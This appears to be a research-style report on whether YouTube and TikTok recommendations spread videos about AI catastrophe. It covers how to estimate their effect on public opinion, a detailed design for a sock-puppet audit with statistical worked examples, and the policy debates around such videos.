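Even a persuasive video changes national opinion only slightly if few additional people see it and much of the effect wears off. A rough estimate multiplies three numbers:

national change = extra share of adults reached × change among them × share of the change that lasts

Suppose 10% of adults see an AI-risk video only because a recommender suggested it. If the video raises belief among them by 8 points and half of that effect fades, the national figure rises by 0.10 × 8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points.

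These inputs are illustrative, though not arbitrary. Ten percent of American adults is about 27 million people, which is generous given the 40 million views estimated for Hall's sample. Many of those views must have come from foreign viewers, repeat viewers and people who would have found the videos anyway. The 8 points fall in the middle of the range from the Existential Risk Observatory's second test, and are probably too high for a typical video because the test had no control group. The assumption about fading is the weakest of the three. The Observatory wrote that about half of such effects tend to last, but it was citing earlier research, not its own measurements.

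| Scenario | Extra adults reached | Change among them | Share that lasts | National change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 10% | 8 points | 50% | 0.4 points |
| Effect as small as in the 2024 poll | 10% | 1.3 points | 50% | 0.07 points |
| Effect as large as for Harvard newcomers | 10% | 12 points | 50% | 0.6 points |
| Nothing fades | 10% | 8 points | 100% | 0.8 points |
| Few extra viewers | 2% | 8 points | 50% | 0.08 points |
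| Half of all adults | 50% | 8 points | 50% | 2 points |
| Wide reach, large effect, no fading | 50% | 12 points | 100% | 6 points |

The share of adults reached makes the biggest difference to the result, because it could plausibly vary more than the other inputs. But even if a recommender showed an AI-risk video to every adult in the country, an 8-point effect that faded by half would raise the national figure by only 4 points.

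No ordinary poll could detect a change of 0.4 points. A pollster would need about 245,000 respondents in each of two polls to have an 80% chance of detecting it on a question that splits the public evenly. The change is also much smaller than the effect of question wording.

The calculation is difficult because most of the experiments measured the average probability that people gave, while polls usually report the share of people who call catastrophe likely. Someone whose estimate rises 8 points, from 15% to 23%, would still tell a pollster that extinction is unlikely, while someone whose estimate rises from 48% to 56% might change their answer. The number of people who change their answer therefore depends on how many were already near the line between "unlikely" and "likely".

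The formula also counts only one dose of persuasion for each extra viewer, but some people watch dozens of AI-risk videos. Suppose recommendations turned 1% of adults into regular viewers and permanently raised their belief by 30 points. The national average would rise by just 0.3 points, but the political effect could still be large if those 2.7 million people wrote to legislators, gave money or voted on the issue. Viewers can also pass on what they have learned to friends who never see a video, and the formula leaves this out.

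### Other reasons people might believe it

News coverage reaches many more people than AI-risk videos do, so it can have more influence even if each report persuades less. To use invented numbers, if coverage of AI danger reached 60% of adults, raised their belief by 3 points and then lost half its effect, national belief would rise by 0.9 points, more than twice the starting estimate for recommendations.

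Before showing participants any article or video, the Existential Risk Observatory asked them to name three events that might cause human extinction within a century. The share who mentioned AI rose from 6.9% in December 2022 to 12.3% in April 2023. The nonprofit suggests that the cause was media coverage of ChatGPT, which was released at the end of November 2022. However, the first round included Dutch participants and the second only Americans, so part of the difference may be between countries. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute had also published its open letter calling for a six-month pause, and at least 80% of the April participants had heard of ChatGPT. News coverage, expert warnings and familiarity with the technology all increased within the same few months, and two surveys can't separate their effects.

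Expert statements can shape opinion without a video, as the public warnings of September 2026 may have done. In the 2023 CAIS statement, experts said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of the public agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, most commonly because they thought other problems were more important. But this doesn't show that the statement persuaded people, since many of the 59% might have agreed with the idea before any expert signed it.

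Expert opinion can even reduce fear. In the 2024 poll of written arguments, the appeal to experts was the least effective at raising people's estimates of the risk. Participants seem to have inferred from it that experts put the risk at around 5%, and many had started with a higher estimate. A video that quotes a survey of AI researchers could therefore reassure an anxious viewer.

The effect of people's own AI use is harder to assess because it could push belief in either direction. Watching a chatbot write a working program in a minute may make superhuman AI easier to imagine, while using one every day to rewrite emails may make AI seem like an ordinary tool. Gallup found that attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026, which is consistent with people growing comfortable with AI but doesn't isolate the effect of using it. Since far more people use AI than watch AI-risk videos,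 an average effect of even one point from using AI could outweigh the estimated effect of recommendations.

Concern that AI will end humanity rose by 19 points among American liberals between 2023 and 2026 but didn't rise among conservatives, which is the strongest reason to doubt that recommendations explain most of the recent change. If a video's effect and the rate at which it fades match the starting estimate, showing every liberal one AI-risk video would account for only 4 of those points. Repeated viewing could account for more, but the videos would also have had to either not reach conservatives or not raise their concern. It seems more likely that people were following politicians and news sources they already trusted.

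## How to run a sock-puppet audit of videos about AI catastrophe

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an audit of how often YouTube or TikTok recommends AI-risk videos. One of the nearest tests is Kapwing's count of AI slop, described in Constantin's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (2026), but Kapwing didn't look for AI-risk videos. The best template is the TikTok audit of other contentious topics by Pecher and colleagues. An auditor could adapt it to AI catastrophe and to YouTube with the steps below.

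### Fix the question and the baseline

The auditor should write down and date one main question before creating any accounts. A good question is whether accounts that have watched AI-risk videos get more of them on the YouTube home page than accounts with no particular interest, and whether that increase is larger than the equivalent increase for videos about other catastrophes. The baseline, which is the share of AI-risk videos on the home pages of accounts with no particular interest, is probably tiny, so the auditor should report differences in percentage points as well as any amplification ratio.

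Without a written plan, auditors can easily mistake chance differences for real ones. Five groups of accounts make ten pairs, so comparing every pair on three feeds takes 30 comparisons. One or two of these will probably look statistically significant by chance (30 × 0.05 = 1.5).

The choice of measure can also change an audit's result. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, researchers had some accounts watch randomly chosen videos for longer than other videos. They expected TikTok to recommend less popular videos as it learned an account's tastes, but popularity fell by only 2% for these accounts, compared with 38% for the control accounts. By that measure, watching had no personalizing effect. When the researchers compared hashtags instead, watching was the strongest signal they tested.

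Readers can suspect a failure at this step if the dated plan omits the main comparison, or if the baseline changes from one result to the next.

### Choose groups that separate AI from alarm

An account trained on AI-risk videos has shown an interest in technology, in AI and in frightening subjects. If it gets more AI-risk videos than an account with no interest, any of the three could be the reason. Five groups can help separate them:

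| Group | Training videos | About AI? | Frightening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interest | A mixture, such as cooking, football and music | No | No |
| General technology | Phones, cars, rockets | No | No |
| AI enthusiasm | Chatbot tutorials, new tools, hopeful forecasts | Yes | No |
| AI risk | AI-risk videos | Yes | Mostly |
| Other catastrophes | Asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change | No | Yes |

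If watching videos about AI is enough to bring recommendations of AI-risk videos, the AI enthusiast accounts should get more of them than the technology group. If watching alarming videos is enough, the accounts that watch asteroid videos should also get more than the technology group, even though they have never watched anything about AI.

The other-catastrophes group also shows whether YouTube recommends AI-risk videos as it does videos on comparable subjects. The group shouldn't rely on climate change alone. Pecher and colleagues found that TikTok recommended almost no climate videos even to accounts trained on them, so AI risk would look favored beside climate change even if TikTok treated it like an ordinary hobby. Pandemic videos may have a similar problem because of rules about medical misinformation. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are probably safer choices. The auditor should report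 results for each subject separately.

The groups can also overlap by accident. Many cheerful videos about new AI tools include a minute on whether AI will kill everyone. The auditor can catch this by labeling the training videos the same way as the recommendations. If the labelers classify some of the enthusiasts' training videos as AI risk, the groups aren't distinct enough.

### Build matched lists of seed videos

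Each account needs roughly 30 seed videos. Pecher and colleagues used 25 on each topic, and Chandio and colleagues used 32. An earlier study, though, found that 22 were enough for YouTube to personalize its recommendations. It's safer to collect about 60 for each group and give each account a random half, in random order. Otherwise the result might depend on one unusual video, particularly if it always came last.

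Pecher and colleagues found their seeds by thinking up simple search phrases, asking GPT-4.1 for more, and trying each one on TikTok by hand. They had to test the phrases because TikTok blocks some searches, often ones about climate change. An auditor of AI-risk videos should search for calm phrases as well as frightening ones ("AI alignment lecture" as well as "AI will kill us all") and include videos that dispute the danger. It would help if two people approved the list, one who fears an AI catastrophe and one who doesn't.

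The lists should be deliberately matched in views, length, age and channel size, because they probably won't match otherwise. Omeonga wa Kayembe found that AI videos about the future tended to come from channels with fewer subscribers, so an auditor who skips this step could end up comparing obscure AI-risk videos with famous chatbot tutorials. The seeds should also be popular enough that the audit doesn't noticeably change their view counts. If 125 accounts each watch a video that had 1,000 views, they raise its total by an eighth.

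A mismatch between the two groups should show up in recommendations unrelated to AI. If the cooking videos recommended to the AI-risk group are much less popular than those recommended to the enthusiasts, YouTube has probably learned that the AI-risk group likes obscure channels.

### Label five things separately

A frightening video can be accurate, and a calm one can predict human extinction. A single label such as "doomer content" would hide these differences, so labelers should answer five questions about each video:

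| Label | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | What is the main subject? | AI risk, other AI, another catastrophe, something else |
| Claimed probability | How likely does the video make an AI catastrophe seem? | No view, unlikely, possible, likely, almost certain |
| Emotional tone | How frightening is the presentation? | Calm, mixed, alarming |
| Accuracy | Are the checkable claims correct? | Correct, minor errors, serious errors, nothing to check |
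| Efficacy | Does the video offer an effective response? | None, something for governments or companies, something for viewers |

The topic label should include skeptical videos, because a debate in which a professor calls extinction a fantasy is still mainly about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Recording the probability of catastrophe claimed in each video distinguishes such debates from warnings. It also lets the auditor measure a drift toward more certain predictions, even if the number of AI-risk videos stays the same.

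Each video needs two labels for emotional tone, one for the title and thumbnail and one for the video itself. Viewers scrolling through a home page see many titles they never click on, and the title may be the most frightening part. Human raters or a language model should judge the tone, since the word-based scores Habib and Nithyanand used could miss a calmly worded warning.

Accuracy is the hardest label to assign. Labelers should judge only claims they can check, such as whether a video describes an experiment correctly or quotes a researcher fairly. Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2035. If labelers agree on a video's topic but their accuracy ratings differ according to their own beliefs about AI, those ratings may be unreliable.

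The labelers shouldn't know which group received a video. At least two people should label the same sample independently, and the auditor should publish how often they agreed on each question.

A large audit also needs a language model to do most of the labeling. Pecher and colleagues encountered 80,000 videos, too many for people to label. They first tested GPT-4.1 on 350 videos they had labeled by hand, and it identified the four contentious topics with 95% to 98% accuracy. Audio transcripts improved its performance by about 2% for topic and 6% for the side a video took. All its errors on topic were false positives, meaning it assigned videos to a topic they didn't belong to. Such errors are a particular problem for a subject as rare as AI risk.

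### How labeling errors swamp a small share

Suppose that 2% of 10,000 recommended videos are AI-risk videos. The labeling model flags 90% of the AI-risk videos (its sensitivity) and leaves 97% of the other videos unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged as AI risk | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-risk videos | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other videos | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

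Flagged videos make up 4.7% of the sample, more than twice the true share of 2%, and only 38% of them (180 of 474) are actually about AI catastrophe. The 3% error rate is low, but it produces 294 false flags because videos on other topics outnumber those about AI catastrophe 49 to 1.

If the auditor knows both rates, a simple correction recovers the true share:

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

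= (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0174 ÷ 0.87 = 2%

Labeling errors can also hide much of a real difference. If one group's true share is 1% and another's is 2%, the apparent shares are 3.9% and 4.7%. The true amplification is 100%, but the uncorrected labels make it look like 22%.

The corrected share depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. With the same apparent share, the true share would be 0.9% if specificity were 96% and 3.1% if it were 98%. To estimate a specificity of about 97% to within one percentage point, the auditor needs to hand-label about 1,100 videos on other subjects.

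A more serious problem is that the error rates may differ between groups. A model is much more likely to mistake a chatbot tutorial for an AI-risk video than to mistake a cake recipe for one. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of ordinary AI videos and no others, and neither group is recommended any AI-risk videos. If ordinary AI videos make up 40% of the enthusiasts' recommendations and 5% of the no-interest group's, the auditor will still report AI-risk shares of 4% and 0.5%, an eightfold difference. To prevent this, the auditor should measure the error rates separately for each group.

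Having people check every flagged video is more reliable. In the example, they would review 474 videos and keep 180, or 1.8% of the total. Checking a random sample of the unflagged videos would show roughly how many the model had missed, though a sample of 1,000 would contain only about two AI-risk videos. Hand-checking on this scale is feasible, since research assistants labeled the languages in all 10,741 videos for the Kyrgyz audit by Escher and colleagues.

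### Work out how many accounts to run

The number of accounts depends on the smallest difference the audit should be able to detect. Suppose the auditor wants to tell a share of 1% from a share of 2%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% threshold for significance. If every recommendation were independent, each group would need:

recommendations = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

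The figure 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

At 100 recommendations per account, 23 accounts might seem to be enough. But recommendations to the same account aren't independent. Once YouTube decides that an account likes AI-risk videos, it may recommend a dozen, while an identical account gets none. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which depends on the number of recommendations per account and the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1:

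design effect = 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1 = 10.9

Each group therefore needs about 25,000 recommendations (2,300 × 10.9), or about 250 accounts.

Even a correlation of 0.1 means that accounts differ a great deal. If the average share of AI-risk videos is 2%, the shares for individual accounts would have a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points. Most accounts would get almost none of these videos, and a few would get many.

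| Shares to tell apart | Recommendations per account | Correlation | Accounts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 100 | 0.1 | 250 |
| 1% and 2% | 20 | 0.1 | 335 |
| 1% and 2% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 235 |
| 1% and 2% | 100 | 0.02 | 70 |
| 1% and 2% | 100 | 0.3 | 710 |
| 1% and 5% | 100 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 100 | 0.1 | 2,560 |

Recording ten times as many recommendations per account barely reduces the number of accounts an audit needs. That number depends much more on how strongly recommendations to the same account are correlated, which nobody has measured for AI-risk videos. A pilot with 20 or 30 accounts per group would give a rough estimate of this correlation.

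If AI-risk videos make up about one in a thousand recommendations, as in the last row, an audit of this size can't tell whether that share has doubled. It can detect whether the recommender responds strongly to accounts that show an interest in AI, but not small changes in what ordinary viewers see.

Five groups of 250 accounts total 1,250, slightly more than the 1,120 that Morosini and colleagues ran on X. At the $8 a month that Chandio and colleagues paid for each account, they would cost $10,000 a month. If labeling errors are random and the auditor relies on the model's labels alone, each group would need about 315 accounts to make up for those errors.

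The analysis should compare average shares per account rather than pool all the recommendations as if they came from one viewer. If removing one or two accounts changes the conclusion, the sample is too small.

### Train the accounts and record three feeds

All the accounts should start by watching the same neutral video. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, noted that YouTube's home page showed no recommendations until a browser had watched at least one video. Their sock puppets watched one about sports. After the neutral video, the auditor can record each account's home page before training begins. The groups' home pages should look alike at this point. If they don't, something other than the seed videos is affecting them.

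The accounts then watch their seeds. Pecher and colleagues did this in one day and waited another day for TikTok to adjust to the new interests. The accounts should watch the seeds for longer than they watch anything else. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* notes that some earlier audits had accounts watch the videos of interest for less time than the others, which would have signaled the opposite of what the researchers intended.

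If the training works, the technology group should soon get more technology videos. If that doesn't happen, the training probably failed, and a low share of AI-risk videos in the AI-risk group would mean nothing. The auditor can also download each account's data to see what the service recorded. *Revisiting* requested its accounts' data from TikTok and found that the watch histories matched what the accounts had watched almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used TikTok only through its website. An audit run in a browser should therefore train its accounts by watching videos, not by liking them or following their creators.

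The auditor should record the feeds in an order that limits how much one affects the next:

1. **Home page.** Record the first 20 recommendations on each of five days, without clicking on any of them.
2. **Up Next.** Open the same few test videos in every account and record the suggestions. If each group opened different videos, the suggestions would mostly reflect those videos.
3. **Short videos.** Swipe through the same number of Shorts in every account, watching each for the same length of time.

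All the groups should run from the same place and at the same time, since new uploads continually change what YouTube can recommend. Chandio and colleagues also ran at least eight identical crawls in each experiment, in case YouTube was testing a new feature on some of them.

Page designs change too. TikTok's design changed several times during the *Revisiting* study and differed between countries. When a change breaks the recording software, the number of recommendations per page usually falls suddenly in every group, or titles go missing. Screenshots let the auditor check what was on the page.

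To measure drift, some accounts should keep watching any AI-risk videos they're offered, along with videos on a neutral subject such as cooking, for at least a week or two. In the TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues, the share of political videos in the politics accounts' feeds dropped to about 20% around the end of the third and sixth days, while TikTok tested other subjects. Auditors who stopped on the third day might have mistaken the drop for a lasting decline.

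### Test whether the feed recovers

A feed full of AI-risk videos matters less if it returns to normal once the viewer stops watching them. To test whether it does, the auditor can randomly assign half of the AI-risk accounts to switch to neutral videos while the rest continue as before.

Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test in *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*. Their accounts watched videos promoting conspiracy theories and false claims about vaccines, then videos debunking them. Watching the debunking videos generally improved the recommendations, though how much varied by topic. For most topics, the number of debunking videos recommended jumped after the accounts had watched just one.

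That jump suggests that YouTube's recommendations respond strongly to the latest video, but earlier videos may still affect them. The auditor could check by having recovered accounts and new accounts watch the same single AI-risk video. If YouTube then recommends more AI-risk videos to the recovered accounts, their earlier viewing still affects what it recommends.

To recover, accounts should watch videos on unrelated subjects, because a video debunking AI doom is still an AI-risk video and would probably lead to more of them. The most likely mistake is to declare success too early, since Up Next can return to normal while the home page still shows the old interest. The auditor should continue until the recovering accounts' home pages match those of the no-interest group, or report that they never did.

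### Repeat the audit on several dates

A single audit describes one service for a few weeks. *Revisiting* repeated older TikTok tests about three years later and found that watching a video had overtaken following a creator as the strongest signal. Feeds had also become more varied. Two accounts that behaved identically had an average hashtag similarity of 10%, compared with 35% in the earlier study.

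A reasonable minimum would be three rounds about six weeks apart, each with new accounts. Half of the accounts could use the original seeds, to keep the rounds comparable, and half could use recent ones, because YouTube may treat old and new videos differently. Seeds tied to a single event will date quickly. *Revisiting* had to abandon one older set-up because it relied on interest in a sports tournament that had long since finished.

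An audit takes much less work to repeat if the first team publishes its code, seed lists and collected recommendations. The *Revisiting* study took about nine person-months, partly because the earlier code was incomplete or missing. Srba and colleagues published their hand-made labels but not their model's predictions, to avoid publicly accusing a creator of spreading misinformation because of a software error. The same caution would make sense for labels that rate a video's accuracy.

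### Hazards and their signs

**News shocks.** If a researcher resigns with a warning about extinction halfway through the audit, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, AI-risk videos may increase in every feed. The auditor can detect this by checking whether their share rises in the no-interest group. Running the groups at the same time helps, but the event can still distort the results. Suppose the share rises from 1% to 3% in the no-interest group and from 3% to 5% in the AI-risk group. The difference is still two percentage points, but amplification relative to the no-interest group falls from 200% to 67%. The auditor should report the weeks before and after the event separately.

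**Paid placement.** In the *Revisiting* study, about one in four TikTok videos was an ad. If the auditor counts ads as recommendations, videos that a group like ControlAI paid to promote could look like ones TikTok or YouTube chose to recommend. The auditor should leave ads out of both the count of AI-risk videos and the total. If 100 items include 25 ads and three recommended AI-risk videos, the AI-risk share of recommendations is 3 out of 75, or 4%, rather than 3%. Sponsored videos on ordinary channels are harder to separate, since the recommender treats them like any other upload. Labeling the ones that disclose sponsorship would at least show how common they are. The same video appearing repeatedly in all five groups is a sign of an ad campaign the auditor missed.

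**Tracking across websites.** YouTube's recommendations may depend on what people read elsewhere. Google collects data from sites that use its services, such as Google Analytics, which runs on about 45% of websites. Chouaki and colleagues tested whether this affects YouTube. They set up 100 sock puppets that weren't logged in to Google and divided them into groups that read extreme-left, left-wing, right-wing, extreme-right or false news articles, plus a control group that read none. Every day for five days, each sock puppet in the reading groups visited 20 articles, staying on each page for up to a minute, then returned to YouTube's home page. Some used Chrome, which allowed tracking, and others used Brave, which blocks it.

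In Chrome, the recommended videos became more similar to false claims listed by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, by 0.0134 on a measure whose maximum is 1. No such increase appeared in Brave. The result is preliminary, the change is small, and the paper gives no margin of error. The measure also can't distinguish a video that repeats a false claim from one that debunks it. Still, a sock puppet that visits news sites between sessions might get AI-risk videos for reasons unrelated to its seeds. Each account should have its own clean browser profile and visit only YouTube. The auditor could then add a group that reads articles about AI catastrophe and watches only neutral videos. If that group gets more AI-risk videos in Chrome but not in Brave, tracking is the likely cause.

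**Bot detection.** Automated accounts can breach a service's terms, and services try to remove them. TikTok banned five of the accounts in the *Revisiting* study toward the end of the audit and another 15 afterward. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers gave up. They suspected their proxy servers, which are meant to make a computer appear to be in another country, because some weren't where the provider said they were. Pecher and colleagues lost none of their 68 accounts. A service may also let an account continue but ignore what it does, which is harder to notice than a ban. Missing watch histories and feeds that never change are both signs of this. The auditor should report bans by group, since losing mainly the most active AI-risk accounts would bias the comparison.

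**Unrealistic viewers.** YouTube's standard reply to this kind of research is that test accounts may not behave like real viewers. After an earlier ISD study, a spokesperson said it was hard to draw conclusions from such accounts, "which may not be consistent with the behavior of real people", WSOC-TV reported. The objection is weaker when an audit compares groups of accounts that differ only in their seed videos. The auditor can also partly answer it by varying how many AI-risk videos the accounts watch, with some watching 30 and others watching one or five among ordinary videos. If only the accounts that watched 30 get more AI-risk recommendations, the finding applies to enthusiasts and not to somebody who watched one video out of curiosity.

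**Language and location.** Results from American accounts may not apply elsewhere. In the *Revisiting* study, changing the country generally reduced the similarity between feeds to about a tenth on a strict measure of shared hashtags, but reduced it much less on a looser one. Local news from the wrong country suggests that a proxy server isn't where it should be. Escher and colleagues avoided that problem by running their audit inside Kyrgyzstan, and got similar results in the capital and in a rural village. When they repeated it in Algeria, they found mostly recitations of the Quran and decided they didn't know enough about local concerns to interpret the results. An audit in German or Hindi would need its own seed lists, and labelers who can recognize jokes about AI catastrophe in that language.

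### How to read three possible results

The table shows the average share of AI-risk videos on the home page in three invented outcomes. In each one, videos about other catastrophes make up 8% of the home page for the group trained on them and 0.5% for the no-interest group.

| Group | Ordinary personalization | A taste for alarm | A path from AI to AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interest | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
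| General technology | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AI enthusiasm | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| AI risk | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Other catastrophes | 0.5% | 4% | 0.5% |

In the case of **ordinary personalization**, the AI-risk group gets 16 times as many AI-risk videos as the no-interest group, and the other-catastrophes group also gets 16 times as many videos on its own subjects. YouTube has responded to an interest in AI catastrophe as it would to an interest in asteroids, and has hardly recommended AI-risk videos to anyone else. The auditor could reasonably conclude that viewers who seek out AI-risk videos will get more of them, but not that YouTube favors the subject.

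If the result shows **a taste for alarm**, accounts that have never watched a video about AI get four times as many AI-risk videos as the AI enthusiasts do. YouTube might be responding to frightening presentation, or it might have learned that people who watch asteroid videos also like videos about superintelligence. The labels for emotional tone can help distinguish these explanations. If presentation matters, the extra AI-risk videos should be mostly alarming, while calm lectures on AI risk remain rare. If the two subjects share an audience, both kinds should become more common. Under either explanation, rules that apply only to videos about AI would not address the cause.

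**A path from AI to AI risk** would come closest to confirming the worry that YouTube leads people from chatbot tutorials to videos about human extinction. But the auditor would first have to check what share of AI video views go to AI-risk videos. If half of the enthusiasts' home page is about AI, and that share is 2%, as Hall's data suggest, popularity alone would predict that about 1% of the home page is AI-risk videos (0.5 × 0.02). A result of 6% would be six times that. But if a news event had raised the share of views to 12%, popularity alone would predict the 6%. The auditor would therefore need to estimate the share of views during the same weeks as the audit.

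## What an audit could tell policymakers

An audit is useful to policymakers only if a decision depends on its results. An audit of AI-risk recommendations could inform at least four decisions, each of which requires different information.

| Decision | Result that should change it | Result that shouldn't | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What platforms put in their risk assessments | Feeds stay full of alarming videos after viewers reject them | A small rise in the average feed | How many real viewers this happens to, and whether it harms them |
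| Whether to tighten disclosure of sponsored videos | Many recommended videos have sponsors they don't disclose | Any amplification figure | Payment records |
| How legislators read polls on AI | Exposure is too rare to explain the polls | Accounts that like AI-risk videos get more of them | Repeated polls and feed experiments |
| How governments communicate about AI risk | Recommended videos often get facts wrong or offer no response to the danger | The overall share of AI-risk videos | Tests of official messages |

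An audit could matter most for **risk assessments**, because the companies' own reports tend to leave out exposure. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish these assessments. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok accepts in its 2025 report that repeatedly viewing similar videos can harm people even if each video follows the rules. But TikTok gives little information on how often similar videos follow the first one, or whether they become more extreme. Its main remedy is to avoid recommending such videos in a row. TikTok supports its rating of the remaining risk by citing removals of rule-breaking videos, which this remedy doesn't address.

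Drift and recovery tests would provide the missing figures for one subject. The auditor should report both average exposure and how much it varies between users. In the German data that interface analyzed, two channels that sometimes carried right-populist or esoteric material made up about 3% of the suggestions beside a video about mRNA vaccines. Yet 273 of 3,506 users (8%) had at least three videos on natural healing, esotericism or vaccine skepticism among their top ten suggestions. An auditor can use sock puppets to find out that such feeds exist, but not how many people have them.

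Policymakers considering disclosure rules need to know how many sponsored videos hide their sponsorship, which an audit alone can't show. Suppose sock puppet accounts receive 200 different AI-risk videos, of which 20 disclose a sponsor. If funders' records show that sponsors paid for 50 of the 200, then 60% of the sponsored videos hid the fact. If sponsors paid for only the 20, all the sponsored videos disclosed it. The audit would find the same 20 disclosures in both cases. It should also cover videos paid for by AI companies and their investors, or a new rule could end up targeting only one side.

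Viewers have the same interest in knowing who paid for a video however they found it, so the argument for disclosure doesn't depend on ranking. EU rules on political advertising, which have applied since October 2025, cover paid messages meant to influence legislation, so they probably cover a sponsored video that calls for a ban on superintelligence. American rules require creators to disclose payment for promoting a product, but it is much less clear that they apply to promoting an opinion.

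Even if an audit found strong amplification, legislators would be wrong to discount polls on AI catastrophe, because a belief that someone picked up from YouTube can still be true and can still decide a vote. An audit is more useful for ruling out an explanation. If accounts with no interest in AI almost never get AI-risk videos, recommendations are unlikely to be why most Americans see a risk. Much of the pressure on legislators also has little to do with extinction. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that developers canceled a record number of data centers in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance.

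Governments that want to inform people about AI risk could use an audit to learn which videos their audience has already been recommended. If most of these videos describe a terrible danger but no response to it, an agency has a reason to explain what regulators and companies are doing. If calm videos are rarely recommended, working with established creators may be better than starting an official channel. The audit would not help the agency decide how large to say the risk is.

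### How much exposure is the right amount?

Researchers auditing recommendations of extremist videos could assume that fewer would be better, since hardly anyone defends recommending white nationalist videos. But people who study AI disagree about whether more exposure to AI-risk videos would be good or bad.

One view is that amplifying these videos spreads misinformation. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. On this view, viewers who see a stream of confident predictions that everyone will be dead by 2030 get a false picture of what experts think, and may lose sleep or change their plans because of it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that the warnings can be sincere and still work as advertising for the companies being criticized,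 because a technology that could wipe out civilization also sounds capable of routine work such as office email.

The opposite view is that the videos are a useful warning. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that even AI developers see a few percent chance that AI could cause human extinction. Some put it far higher, as Evan Hubinger did in September 2026. If they are right, people have a strong interest in hearing about the danger while governments can still act, and a feed that mentions it in one video in a thousand may mention it far too rarely. Amplifying the videos would then be as reasonable as amplifying evacuation notices before a hurricane.

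The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Somebody can reject the claim that extinction is imminent and still think it a real possibility later, so a video may give the wrong date for a risk that still warrants concern. The audit design at least avoids conflating the error with the risk, because it labels the claimed probability separately from accuracy.

A third view is that most AI-risk videos are arguments about an uncertain future, like videos about whether a war is coming, rather than misinformation or public-safety notices. On this view, a free society lets people make and watch such videos, and amplification that only follows viewers' interests isn't a problem anyone needs to solve.

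An audit can't show which of these views is right, because the right amount of exposure depends on things it doesn't measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that showing somebody a warning does 1 unit of harm through distress and lost time, and does 50 units of good if the danger is real and none otherwise. Showing it is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 2% (1 ÷ 50). Someone who puts that chance at 10% should therefore want more warnings than someone who puts it at 0.1%, even if they agree on every figure in the audit. The hundredth warning also does less good than the first, so the right number of further warnings depends on how many a viewer has already seen.

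Setting the share of AI-risk videos to match experts' average estimate of the risk wouldn't help, because the attention a risk deserves doesn't depend only on how likely it is. Every house should have a smoke alarm, for example, even though house fires are rare.

Some findings would matter on all three views, such as evidence that videos misquote researchers or misdescribe experiments, or that feeds keep recommending videos that frightened viewers have asked not to see.

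### Did donors manufacture the fear?

David Sacks has accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing Americans' distrust of AI. For this to be true, donors must have paid for the message, it must have reached the public, and it must have changed people's minds. The first claim is partly true, since a few donors paid for much of the work on existential risk, but they mostly funded research.

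View counts partly support Sacks on the second point. Videos that 80,000 Hours made or ControlAI sponsored received at least 12.3 million (44%) of the 28 million views of the five hit videos listed earlier. This share probably overstates the role of nonprofits, because they publicize their successes. An auditor could get a better estimate by calculating the exposure share with and without videos from known funders. A drop from 3% to 1% when those videos were excluded would support Sacks's claim on this subject, but a drop to only 2.8% would not.

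His evidence for the third claim is much weaker. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he cited polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries also differ in many other ways, including economic growth, press freedom and trust in government. Adelstein replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about, and the polls on salience support him.

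Sacks has since offered a rival explanation. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) quoted him saying of AI company chiefs, "They're scaring the bejeezus out of the public." This seems more plausible, because executives' warnings get far more news coverage than nonprofits' videos do, and it would mean that donors account for less of the public's fear.

### Do AI developers hide criticism on their own platforms?

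Google develops Gemini and owns YouTube. Meta, ByteDance and Elon Musk's xAI also have ties to both AI models and social media. Any of them could demote videos that threaten its AI business, and outsiders might not notice.

Nobody seems to have published an audit that tests whether YouTube suppresses videos about AI risk. The success of the AI 2027 film is some evidence against blanket suppression, though the film might have done even better on a platform with no stake in AI.

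The companies may not have a motive to hide talk of extinction. If Serazio is right, such talk makes their products sound powerful. Musk himself endorsed the call for a slowdown in September 2026. Resistance to data centers is a more direct threat. Axios quoted Morgan Stanley analysts who called public pushback "a binding constraint" on building them. A company protecting its profits might leave doomsday videos alone and demote videos about electricity bills. An audit of suppression should include both kinds of video.

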